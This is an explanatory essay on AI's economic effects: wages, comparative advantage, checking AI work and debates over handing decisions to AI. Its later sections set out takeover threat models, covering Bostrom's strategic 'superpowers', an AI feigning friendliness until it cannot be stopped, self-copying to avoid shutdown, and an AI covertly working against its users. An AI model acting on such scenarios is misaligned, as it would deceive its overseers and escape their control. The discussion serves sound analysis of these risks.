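The studies' results may also conflict less than they appear to. The two advantages, 6.8 and 6.0 cents, differ by only 0.8 cents, but the reported p-value of 0.79 implies a margin of error on that difference of about six cents either way. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a preference for human designers worth about six cents, which would nearly cancel the AI's advantage.

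Most plausibly, people care who made the things they keep, display or associate with a particular person, and care much less who made the things they simply use. Neither experiment tested nursing, teaching or any other face-to-face service, although these services make up most of Imas's relational sector. McGurk and Khachaturov expect the preference for humans to be strong in professional care and education but weaker in companionship, where some people already form emotional bonds with chatbots.

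Buyers must also be able to recognise human work to act on a preference for it. When games were unlabelled, buyers put the chance that a human had designed them at 59% for AI-designed games and 58% for human-designed ones. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want reliable ways to verify human work, because otherwise sellers could charge the premium for human work on something a machine had made.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

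In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about which decisions people should keep. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

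Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei told The New York Times that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that society should not accept a handover. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

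On the day Mills's article appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* (2026) reports that he argued the case against autocracy also applies to government by AI. Autocrats have always claimed to make better or faster decisions than democracies, and Amodei thinks self-determination would matter more even if they were right. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he accused the article of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

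This distinction removes much of the disagreement, since the other companies are also building systems that complete whole tasks. But some decisions fall on both sides of Amodei's line. Deciding which patient receives a donated kidney is a life-critical task with measurable results, and an AI might save more lives than a committee. It is also a public decision about whether to favour the young, the sickest or those who have waited longest. Amodei's February remark seems to support letting an AI decide, which seems to conflict with his argument about self-determination.

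On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If governments made that principle law, control of AI systems would be reserved for people by public decision, as voting and jury service are. All three would stay reserved only as long as governments kept and enforced the rules.

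### What is human authority worth if people only approve AI advice?

Suppose an official must approve every decision, and an AI's advice is nearly always better than the official's judgment. If the official overrules the AI, the results will usually get worse, as they did when people overruled an AI's judgments about which hotel reviews were fake. If the official always agrees, the approval has no effect on the outcome.

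Formal authority can survive for centuries after someone else has taken over the decisions. A British bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but Parliament decides what the law will be, and no monarch has refused assent since 1708.

A veto can shape decisions even when nobody uses it, because an adviser who expects a bad proposal to be rejected may never make it. But this works only if the person with the veto can recognise a bad proposal. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Voters and ministers could still reject proposals then, but they would have little idea which ones to reject.

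People are in a stronger position when they choose goals than when they judge methods. An AI may know far better than a health minister how many lives each possible budget would save. But it is not better in the same sense at deciding how to weigh a child's life against those of several elderly patients, because no measurement settles that question. The minister could accept every forecast and still make that decision. However, if the AI picks three budgets to present out of thousands, it has already made part of the decision. To keep control of the goals, the minister would need to be able to ask for other options and get independent advice about them.

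Competition may erode this control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that decision-makers will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will lose out. A company whose managers study each recommendation for a week will struggle against one that acts immediately. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. If economies and states could run without it, governments might have less reason to care what citizens wanted, even if citizens could still vote.

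Governments could resist the tendency their argument describes by making every competitor follow the same rules. Those rules would have to require more than a person's signature. The guardrails that 10 Downing Street listed with Burnham's call include that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. An organisation could test both abilities by planting mistakes in an AI's advice to see how many its staff catch, and by having staff practise refusing the advice to see whether work can continue. If a hospital's staff missed most of the mistakes, or the hospital could not function for a day without following the AI's advice, the AI would in practice be making the decisions, even if the law still assigned them to people.

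## Would people still have work if AI were better at everything?

People might still have work even at tasks that no law reserves for them and that customers would be happy for a machine to do. Doing one task means giving up the chance to do another, so being better at a task isn't enough to settle who should do it. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026) gives the textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because an hour of typing is worth much less than an hour of making deals.

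In economics, whoever is better at a task has an *absolute advantage* in it, and whoever gives up the least other output by doing the task has a *comparative advantage*. An AI could have an absolute advantage over people in every task, but not a comparative advantage in every task.

### A worked example

Suppose that an AI unit and a person can each spend an hour on research or on teaching:

| | Research results per hour | Lessons per hour | Results given up for each lesson |
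|---|---|---|---|
| AI unit | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Person | 0.1 | 2 | 0.05 |

Suppose an AI is a thousand times better than a person at research and a hundred times better at teaching. In the time each takes to give a lesson, the AI could produce half a research result and the person only a twentieth of one, so the person should teach. In an hour, the person can give two lessons, which saves the AI 36 seconds. The AI can use that time to produce one more research result, which would take the person ten hours.

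Comparative advantage determines which job the person does, but the price of *compute*, or computing power, limits the wage. In the same example, if an AI hour costs $10, the AI can give a lesson for five cents, so nobody would pay more than ten cents for the two lessons the person gives in an hour. The most the person can earn in an hour is therefore a hundredth of the price of an AI hour. If that price were $10,000, the limit would be $100.

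A wage of $0.10 an hour would not necessarily mean poverty if other prices were equally low. An hour's pay would buy one research result or two lessons, at least as much of either as the person could produce in an hour without AI. The danger is that food and housing might not become as cheap, because they also require land and energy.

### Will AI time stay expensive?

Smith thinks people could keep well-paid jobs because compute will always be limited. In his example, the compute used for a doctor's appointment produces $1,000 of value but could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment but has nothing more valuable to do, so the human sees the patient. Smith adds that more abundant AI would not change this, because a richer society would have more uses for AI, which would keep its time valuable.

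This works only if the supply of AI can't keep up with demand. If companies can supply another AI hour for $10, they will keep adding hours until the best remaining use is worth about $10, however valuable the earlier uses were. Smith argues that supply will lag because the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. But chips have become far more powerful, so a given amount of computing has become cheaper.

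### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen in the long run under two premises. The first is that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough compute, and the second is that compute is limited at any moment but grows without limit over time. Restrepo calls the first condition AGI, but it is much stronger than matching a typical person at most cognitive tasks. It includes physical work, which AI does by controlling machines, and work that involves dealing with people. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, for example with an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly and is always available.

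The model also assumes *constant returns to scale*, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output, and competitive markets that pay workers and owners of compute what they add to output. For each task:

Work done = human labour + compute used ÷ α

Here α (alpha) is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour at that task. If α is 50, 100 units of compute do the work of two units of labour.

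Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work keeps rising or each extra unit keeps becoming more valuable. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can grow without limit while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. Restrepo's possible examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of academic economists.

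AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work. Suppose only people farmed while AI did everything else. The number of farmers is limited, so food would become scarcer relative to other goods and its price would keep rising. At some point, compute would be worth more in farming than in its existing uses. People could go on farming, but AI would farm too.

This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, which suggests that AI and people should specialise. Restrepo answers in his slides with an example in which AI makes bread and people make wine. As compute grows, bread production keeps rising but wine production doesn't, so AI should make some wine as well. It can be efficient for a large enough trading partner to produce both goods.

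People can keep doing supplementary work because its value does not keep rising. If enough people want to be potters, pottery may pay so little that using compute for it would be a waste. These jobs could last indefinitely, but their wages could not keep growing, because at some point using AI would be cheaper.

### Why labour's share shrinks while wages need not

If all work is a bottleneck, the long-run results reduce to three equations:

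- Output = A × (compute + human labour measured in compute)
- Wage = A × compute that the worker saves
- Labour's share of income = human labour measured in compute ÷ (compute + human labour measured in compute)

The variable A is the output from one more unit of compute, which is also the price of compute. In the worked example, the person saves a hundredth of an AI hour by teaching but only a thousandth by doing research, so the person teaches. The second equation then gives the same wage as before, a hundredth of $10, or 10 cents. Wages are lower than this in supplementary jobs that AI doesn't do.

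Suppose all human labour is equivalent to 100 units of compute, the economy has 900 units of compute, and each unit produces $1 of output. Output is $1,000, and workers receive $100, or 10%. If compute grows tenfold, output rises to $9,100. Workers still receive $100, but this is now only 1.1% of the total. As compute keeps growing, labour's share approaches zero, even though wages don't fall.

Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second, that all present computers together perform 10^21, and that the total could eventually reach as much as 10^54. On these figures, compute would have to double 13 to 23 times to match eight billion brains. This assumes that an AI needs about as much compute as a brain to do a person's work, and nobody knows whether it does.

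Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Suppose a representative group of them moved to a "no-AGI zone" and worked as people used to. Under constant returns, they would produce as much as they earned in the old economy. If they earned less than that in the new economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already maximises output, so their wages can't be lower than before.

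This argument applies to workers as a whole, so individual workers can still lose pay. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, people move between tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If the obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to automate a task, a breakthrough can make wages drop suddenly. When AI takes over the last task that only people with a particular skill could do, those people lose the extra pay they earned for being irreplaceable.

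### Where the model might fail

In a commentary in *Discussion*, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute at all, but today's workers would start from partial automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job, so the rest of the transition could hurt workers. The owners of AI might also gain so much political power that workers no longer receive the value they add to output.

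Thompson and colleagues doubt that AI could replace athletes, since the appeal of sport depends on human struggle. But they show that this matters little for growth, because AI only has to do enough tasks for output to keep rising while the rest stay fixed.

They have more serious doubts about compute. The annual fall in the price of microprocessors, adjusted for quality, slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Graphics chips, which do most AI computing, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can partly make up for slower hardware progress, as they have in the past. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that people will remain the cheaper choice for some visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halves every year. If AI stays too expensive for most work, companies may have little reason to build more compute, and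 its growth could stop.

In that case, labour's share of income would stop falling before it reached zero. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, reaches a similar result by assuming that some essential physical work needs enormous amounts of compute or is impossible to automate. In a numerical example where physical and cognitive work each earn half of all income, AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92 years. Between those two points, labour's share is roughly one half, and it would stay at that level if AI could never do the physical work.

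Bara's dates are only illustrative, partly because the example has about 500,000 full-time workers. With the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, both transitions would come about 44 years later at the same rate of compute growth. The general result matters more for superintelligence because many definitions count only cognitive tasks, so an AI could meet them while people still earned a large share of income from physical work.

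### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Restrepo's claim about total wages assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If land is also scarce, people in a no-AGI zone would have to outbid AI companies for farmland. The economists Benzell and Fradkin make this objection on their podcast, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* A powerful AI might also have already used the wood that people would need to start again.

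Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* develops the point with a standard formula:

Output = technology × labour^a × capital^b × land^c, where a + b + c = 1

If AI can replace workers completely, adding AI is like adding labour. Suppose the exponents on labour, capital and land (a, b and c) are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed. Output then grows only about 500-fold, so output per worker, counting AI as workers, falls by half, and the wage falls by the same proportion. In Restrepo's terms, A falls as land becomes scarcer, and wages fall with it.

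Better technology could offset this. In the example, it would have to double output from the same inputs, which seems quite possible if AI speeds up research. But Epoch AI argues that technology can't improve forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, more AI would mean lower wages. When all workers are human, wages below subsistence eventually reduce their number, which pushes wages back up, but if AI could replace those workers, wages could keep falling towards the cost of running the AI.

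Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage or protect people from theft or force. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem assumes each side can choose to be left alone.

Smith largely accepts the argument about land and energy. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they lost their jobs because people could use the city land and human care they needed more profitably elsewhere. In his 2026 introduction to the 2024 essay, Smith says that comparative advantage will keep people in good jobs if some limit applies to AI and not to people. He therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

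Restrepo replies that AI could also expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise. That rise in combined income would not help a worker who owned no land and whose rent had gone up.

Forecasts vary widely. Epoch AI's article gives, as a rough guess, a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence by 2045 and a two-in-three chance by 2125. Benzell gives about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin suggests 80%. These are personal judgments about a world with no close precedent. People could also live well on low wages if they owned shares in AI or received public payments.

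### Could people cost more to employ than they add?

A different objection is that some people might not be worth hiring even for free. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith's original essay, notes that an AI might finish a job faster than a customer could explain it to a person. People may also waste valuable materials or do worse work. A patient who could have a safer AI surgeon would not choose a human one just because the AI had more profitable things to do.

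In the worked example, an hour of the person's teaching saves 36 seconds of AI time. If the AI has to spend a minute planning and checking those lessons, hiring the person wastes AI time even if they work for free. Scarcer compute doesn't help, because it raises the value of the AI's minute and the 36 seconds by the same proportion. Restrepo's first equation leaves out this possibility, because in it human labour always adds to the work done. Fradkin doubts that people, who would still need to be fed, could make a positive contribution in an automated chip factory.

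The objection is weaker for work that people can do for each other without using any AI time, such as a music teacher giving lessons in a living room. But the teacher would have work only if pupils preferred those lessons to better AI lessons that cost five cents, perhaps because they like learning from a person.

### Losing work to an AI that is worse

People can also lose work to an AI that isn't better than they are. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model a small economy with six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but help others work together. Companies can run any number of AI copies at a cost of 1 each. People who don't work for a company receive a fixed outside income, initially 0.25.

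When the AI becomes better than every human at coding, writing and coordination, the coordinators lose their jobs, but all twelve coders and writers keep working in a small niche market because they are cheap enough to compete with AI. Imas and colleagues claim this result only for AI at the threshold of superintelligence, not for more capable AI.

They then raise the outside income to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy, and use a weaker AI that is worse than the best human at all three abilities. As its coordination gradually improves, companies staffed only by AI become cheaper than companies staffed by people, and the number of coders and writers in work drops suddenly from twelve to zero. This happens because each AI copy is fairly good at both coding and writing, and companies don't have to match an outside income to employ it. Employment in the model would be the same whether the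 workers' outside income came from a comfortable pension or a badly paid odd job, but how much they suffer depends on which it is.

### Which results depend on scarce compute?

Smith's optimism requires compute to stay scarce, while Restrepo's main results require it to keep growing. The claims in this debate rest on different conditions:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| People have a comparative advantage in some task | AI time is limited and has other uses |
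| That advantage brings a good wage | AI time stays expensive compared with food, housing and energy |
| Some supplementary work stays with people | Using compute for it costs more than paying people |
| AI does all bottleneck work, and labour's share tends to zero | Compute grows without limit, and AI can do every kind of work |
| Workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI | Labour and compute are the only scarce resources, and markets are competitive |

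### Checking AI's work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the main scarcity to be people's capacity to check AI's work. They argue that the cost of using AI to do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. If every hundred hours of AI work needed one hour of human checking, and people had only a thousand hours for checking, useful AI work would be limited to 100,000 hours, however much compute there was.

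This contradicts Restrepo's first premise, because checking would be bottleneck work that AI could not take over. Catalini and colleagues therefore answer his title with "humans will indeed be missed". They see three jobs for people: verifying AI's work and taking responsibility for it, settling conflicts between values, and acting in situations too new for the available data to guide them.

But Catalini and colleagues call each of these roles "precarious". Experts learn their judgment by doing routine work early in their careers, and AI is taking over that work. The paper cites a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This drop in junior workers will leave fewer experienced checkers later. Today's experts also help to replace themselves because their corrections become training data, a problem the paper calls the "Codifier's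 Curse".

Employers may not pay people to check AI's work, even when checking is valuable. A company that skips it saves money immediately, while its customers or the public may bear much of the harm from any mistakes. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies pay for this harm. They also suggest using AI to give beginners realistic practice, which could replace some of the experience they no longer get at work.

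The role of human checkers is especially uncertain under the strictest definitions of superintelligence. Checking is a cognitive task, so an AI that outperformed everyone at essentially all such tasks would probably find more mistakes than a human inspector. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, so people could still be useful if they noticed different mistakes and seldom raised false alarms.

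## Which tasks give power over people, and would an AI still need human workers?

An AI's chances of gaining power over people depend on a fairly short list of tasks, and wages are a poor guide to which tasks those are. Hairdressing employs far more people than breaking into computer networks, but a government would not worry about an AI that cut hair better than anyone. An AI's chances of keeping power also depend on whether it needs people to mine its raw materials, run its power stations and repair its machines.

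### Six strategic skills

Bostrom's 2014 book lists six skills that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world, which he calls "superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises what each one is for:

| Skill | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
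| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing computing power, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

Most of what people do for a living is not on this list, so an AI could be mediocre at translation, medicine and music and still be very dangerous.

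Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if the AI substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation at it. For hacking, this is harder than outperforming every human hacker, because the rest of civilisation includes security companies and their AI systems. If rivals catch up, an AI can lose a superpower without getting any worse at the task. Its status wouldn't change under a definition of superintelligence that compares it with the experts of 2010.

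Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. The holder could be an AI, a company or a state. His nearest historical parallel is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It might have been able to use them to impose a world government, but it did not try. An AI with such an advantage might not use it either, depending on its goals.

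Whether a lead becomes decisive depends partly on timing. A developer six months ahead of its rivals gains little if turning better AI into military power takes two years, but it could gain a great deal if its AI went from human level to far beyond it in a few weeks. *The Problem* (2024), by MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, cites Go as a precedent for such a fast jump. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. But a Go program can practise against itself millions of times, and nobody can practise taking over a country that way, so progress in strategy or social manipulation could be slower.

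### How one skill can make up for another

An AI that lacks one of the six skills may be able to get it by using another. Bostrom's example is an AI that uses its skill at AI research to build social skills for itself. The discussion of *Superintelligence 8* describes other routes. An extraordinarily persuasive AI that could not improve its own design could get human researchers to improve it. An AI with plenty of money and ordinary social skills could hire them. It could get the money from hacking or business, or from good technology research if it knew how to sell the results.

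Bostrom's takeover scenario depends on this kind of substitution. Researchers build an AI that gets steadily better at improving itself, until it does most of that work. It then develops whichever superpowers it still lacks, makes a long-term plan while appearing friendly, and acts openly only once it expects that no one can stop it. At the start of this process, the AI would not meet most definitions of superintelligence.

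Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in Arbital's entry on superintelligence that full superintelligence is usually sufficient for a given danger but rarely necessary. He therefore recommends identifying the particular ability that creates each problem. For example, an AI that copied itself to other computers to avoid being shut down would need to know that its operators might switch it off and be good at getting into those computers, but it would not need to be good at physics or poetry.

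Substitution has limits, though, because each exchange takes time and usually involves other people, who may refuse or raise the alarm. One participant in the reading group worried about an AI that traded shares well enough to acquire much of the world's wealth. Another answered that governments would close the electronic markets before letting one trader dominate them. Money gives power only while other people accept it. A third participant was more concerned about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, because it would know how to act in the physical world. Such a company would also be harder to close if cities depended on its deliveries.

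Poor strategy may be the hardest weakness for an AI to make up for. The AI can hire a better strategist, but only if it can tell good advice from bad.

Bostrom also argues that a patient, careful AI with no opponents would not need much ability to spread eventually through much of the reachable universe. Human-level intelligence would be enough, and so would some sets of skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas. On Earth, however, an AI would have opponents, at least at first.

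### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Bostrom argues that humans dominate other animals because of a fairly small improvement in mental abilities, and that much greater intelligence could therefore bring much greater power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who points out that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might instead be like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains but do not rule over mice.

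Members of the reading group suggested that humans owe their power less to individual intelligence than to language and writing, which let each generation build on what earlier ones learned. This weakens Bostrom's inference but is not very reassuring about AI, because models learn from a large part of what people have written and can pass information to each other much faster than people can.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI to other transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into capability and power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and argue that treating the two as one thing has confused the debate about superintelligence. A system can be extremely capable and have very little power if it has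 no money, legal rights, machines or permission to act.

AI as Normal Technology argues that people became powerful mainly through knowledge and tools. In his keynote for the paper, Narayanan adds that a visitor from the ancient past would find us superintelligent, although our brains are no better than theirs. AI is another such tool, so when it improves, the people who use it become more capable too. Narayanan therefore sees a race between people using AI and AI acting alone, and he thinks people can win it.

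This view affects Bostrom's list in two ways. First, self-improvement would not give an AI everything else it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essay, also in AI as Normal Technology, argues that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems, which cannot remove them by redesigning themselves. The words "and should be" matter because an external limit, such as a locked bank account, works only while people keep it in place. Second, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, social manipulation is a weaker skill than Bostrom supposed. But an AI could often offer people a good salary instead of persuading them to act against their interests.

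*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) draws a similar distinction from the careers of powerful people. Most people don't use "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, since by that definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel argues that political leaders are powerful because millions of people accept their authority and cooperate with them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

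The Stalin example is less of a problem for Legg and Hutter's definition, which scores an agent across a huge range of environments. Stalin succeeded in one environment, and for most of his career he had a state behind him. He might have achieved little as a farmer in Peru. But this supports Patel's main point, because it shows that power depends on position as well as ability, and tests of ability do not measure position. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related criticism of Bostrom's book, that it uses three different conceptions of intelligence. One is the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks, and another is a quantity measurable on a single scale. An AI could score highly on either without controlling anything.

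### Replies to the distinction

MIRI includes power in its definition of superintelligence, which it describes as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". A brilliant system that could not fight or trade would not qualify. Under this definition, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives reason to doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence soon, but no reason to think that one would be safe.

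A reader of Patel's essay replied that an AI could have both a physicist's talents and a politician's, and could run as thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals. The copies could avoid much of the effort that human organisations put into getting people with different aims to work together. They would still need either human cooperation or a way to manage without people.

Patel expects automated companies to outcompete the rest "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI outthinking everyone. This would also shift power away from people, but more gradually and without a plot.

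*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. This objection matters for the race Narayanan describes, because he assumes that the AI people use is on their side. If a company relied on an AI for security and the AI secretly worked against it, the AI would make the company weaker.

People could also hand over power voluntarily. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan says chief executives could one day leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. Executives who always followed its advice would keep only formal authority. In the keynote, Narayanan argues that companies owned and run by AI would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the AI had good goals, and that policymakers should prevent such companies. Preventing them would probably take binding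 rules, given the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### What would an AI need to survive without people?

AI also depends on people physically, since people make its chips, maintain its data centers and supply its electricity. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a milestone for the end of this dependence could be a *self-sufficient AI* population. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power supplies and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

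Just to keep running, the AIs would have to use robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace their chips, buildings and power lines. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies onto the same hardware. After that they would need more hardware, which requires a long chain of work:

1. Mining high-purity quartz.
2. Turning the quartz into silicon wafers.
3. Etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines.
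4. Constructing buildings to hold the chips.
5. Building power sources to run them.

Every link in the supply chain depends on others. A lithography machine has thousands of parts, which require metals that have to be mined and transported. Over longer periods, the AIs would also have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science far beyond what humans know.

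If a production chain has 50 essential steps and robots can do 49 of them, people do only 2% of the steps, but production still stops without them once stocks run out. An AI is therefore self-sufficient only if it and its robots can do *all* the essential tasks in the chain, whereas superintelligence requires only "nearly all". An AI could outperform every human at essentially all cognitive tasks and still be unable to do a necessary physical task, such as replacing a broken pump.

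Self-sufficiency also depends on what people have let AI do. If an AI could run a power station but people had never given it the robots to do so, it might not be able to take over quickly enough after people died. Cotra sees this as an advantage of the definition, because she expects companies to automate the whole chain soon after it becomes possible, and thinks anyone who doesn't expect this really disagrees with her about the future.

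### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures how much a sector of the economy depends on humans and on AIs by asking what would happen to its output if either all the humans or all the AIs were removed.

- *Adequacy* is the first point at which the AIs alone would produce anything at all.
- *Parity* is the first point at which removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans.
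- *Supremacy* is the first point at which removing the humans would increase output.

In the table, each sector produces 100 units when humans and machines work together. The farming figures follow Cotra's estimates, and the others are invented to illustrate the definitions.

| Stage | Output without humans | Output without machines |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | Well under 10 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 20 |
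| Parity | 30 | 20 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 1 |

Farmers would lose well over 90% of their harvest without tractors and other machines, but there would be no harvest at all if no farmers ran the machines. Removing either the people or the machines can eliminate nearly all the output, because each needs the other.

None of these definitions depends on whether an AI is better than a person at any particular task. An adequate AI could be worse than people at everything, as long as it could somehow complete every essential step. At parity, people would probably still be better at many important parts of the work. At supremacy, people would add as little as a human partner adds to a modern chess computer, and their help would not be worth the trouble of dealing with them or the cost of their food.

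Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power supply. She thinks AI is probably not yet adequate at research. She expects that progress would stop within weeks if huge teams of AI agents replaced all the human researchers, but she is not certain. Nobody is likely to test this, because a company gains nothing by handing its research to AIs that can barely do it.

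Small changes to such definitions can matter a lot. Cotra notes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, choosing a different definition can easily double or triple the forecast time until it arrives. Earlier in 2026, she had defined full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, which is somewhat beyond parity and far beyond adequacy.

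### Why Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within ten years

In January 2026, Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In a later post, she wrote that she expects AI to become adequate at AI research within a couple of years and to reach parity about two years after that. AI companies would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, which could bring supremacy in research within another year. The resulting AIs would need far less data to learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and chip manufacturing. Automating AI production would then mainly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough robots.

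She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. The industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that were slow to automate.

At the last of Cotra's milestones, supremacy in production, AIs would have mastered so many physical skills that people would be worse than useless at any goal whose success an outsider could verify, such as launching a rocket or generating electricity. Every country would depend on a fully automated army, and she thinks AI systems could then easily take over the world if they wanted to.

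### Grounds for doubt

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued against this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that self-sufficient AI will arrive within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never will. His median estimate is 50 years.

His first reason is that physical technologies spread slowly even when they work. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but they are still not everywhere. Waymo has working self-driving cars but will still need years to replace most taxis. Once there is a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to reach the hundred million or more cheap, reliable robots that could replace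 people.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about whether robots mainly lack good bodies or good brains. Cotra thinks the brains are the bigger problem, as they were for self-driving cars, and that better AI could do much more with the robot bodies companies already build. Lee emphasises the human hand's many touch sensors and precise movements, and the body's durability. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, whereas a robot is not worth buying if its elbow motor wears out after a week.

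A rough calculation shows how much durability matters. If factories made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years, about half of them in the last year. That is in line with Cotra's estimate that an AI civilisation would need millions of bodies. But if each robot lasted only a week, that final year's production would keep fewer than 100,000 working at any time.

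Much of the knowledge that chip factories rely on was never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because doing so is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by experiment.

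Lee's most serious objection is that companies would have little reason to automate the last few per cent of a job. He expects them to use cheap specialised robots for 95% to 99% of the work and to hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine or repairing it. An AI could not be self-sufficient until those tasks were automated too. They are also scattered across the world, and some would need a person on site, for example at a mine in Chile.

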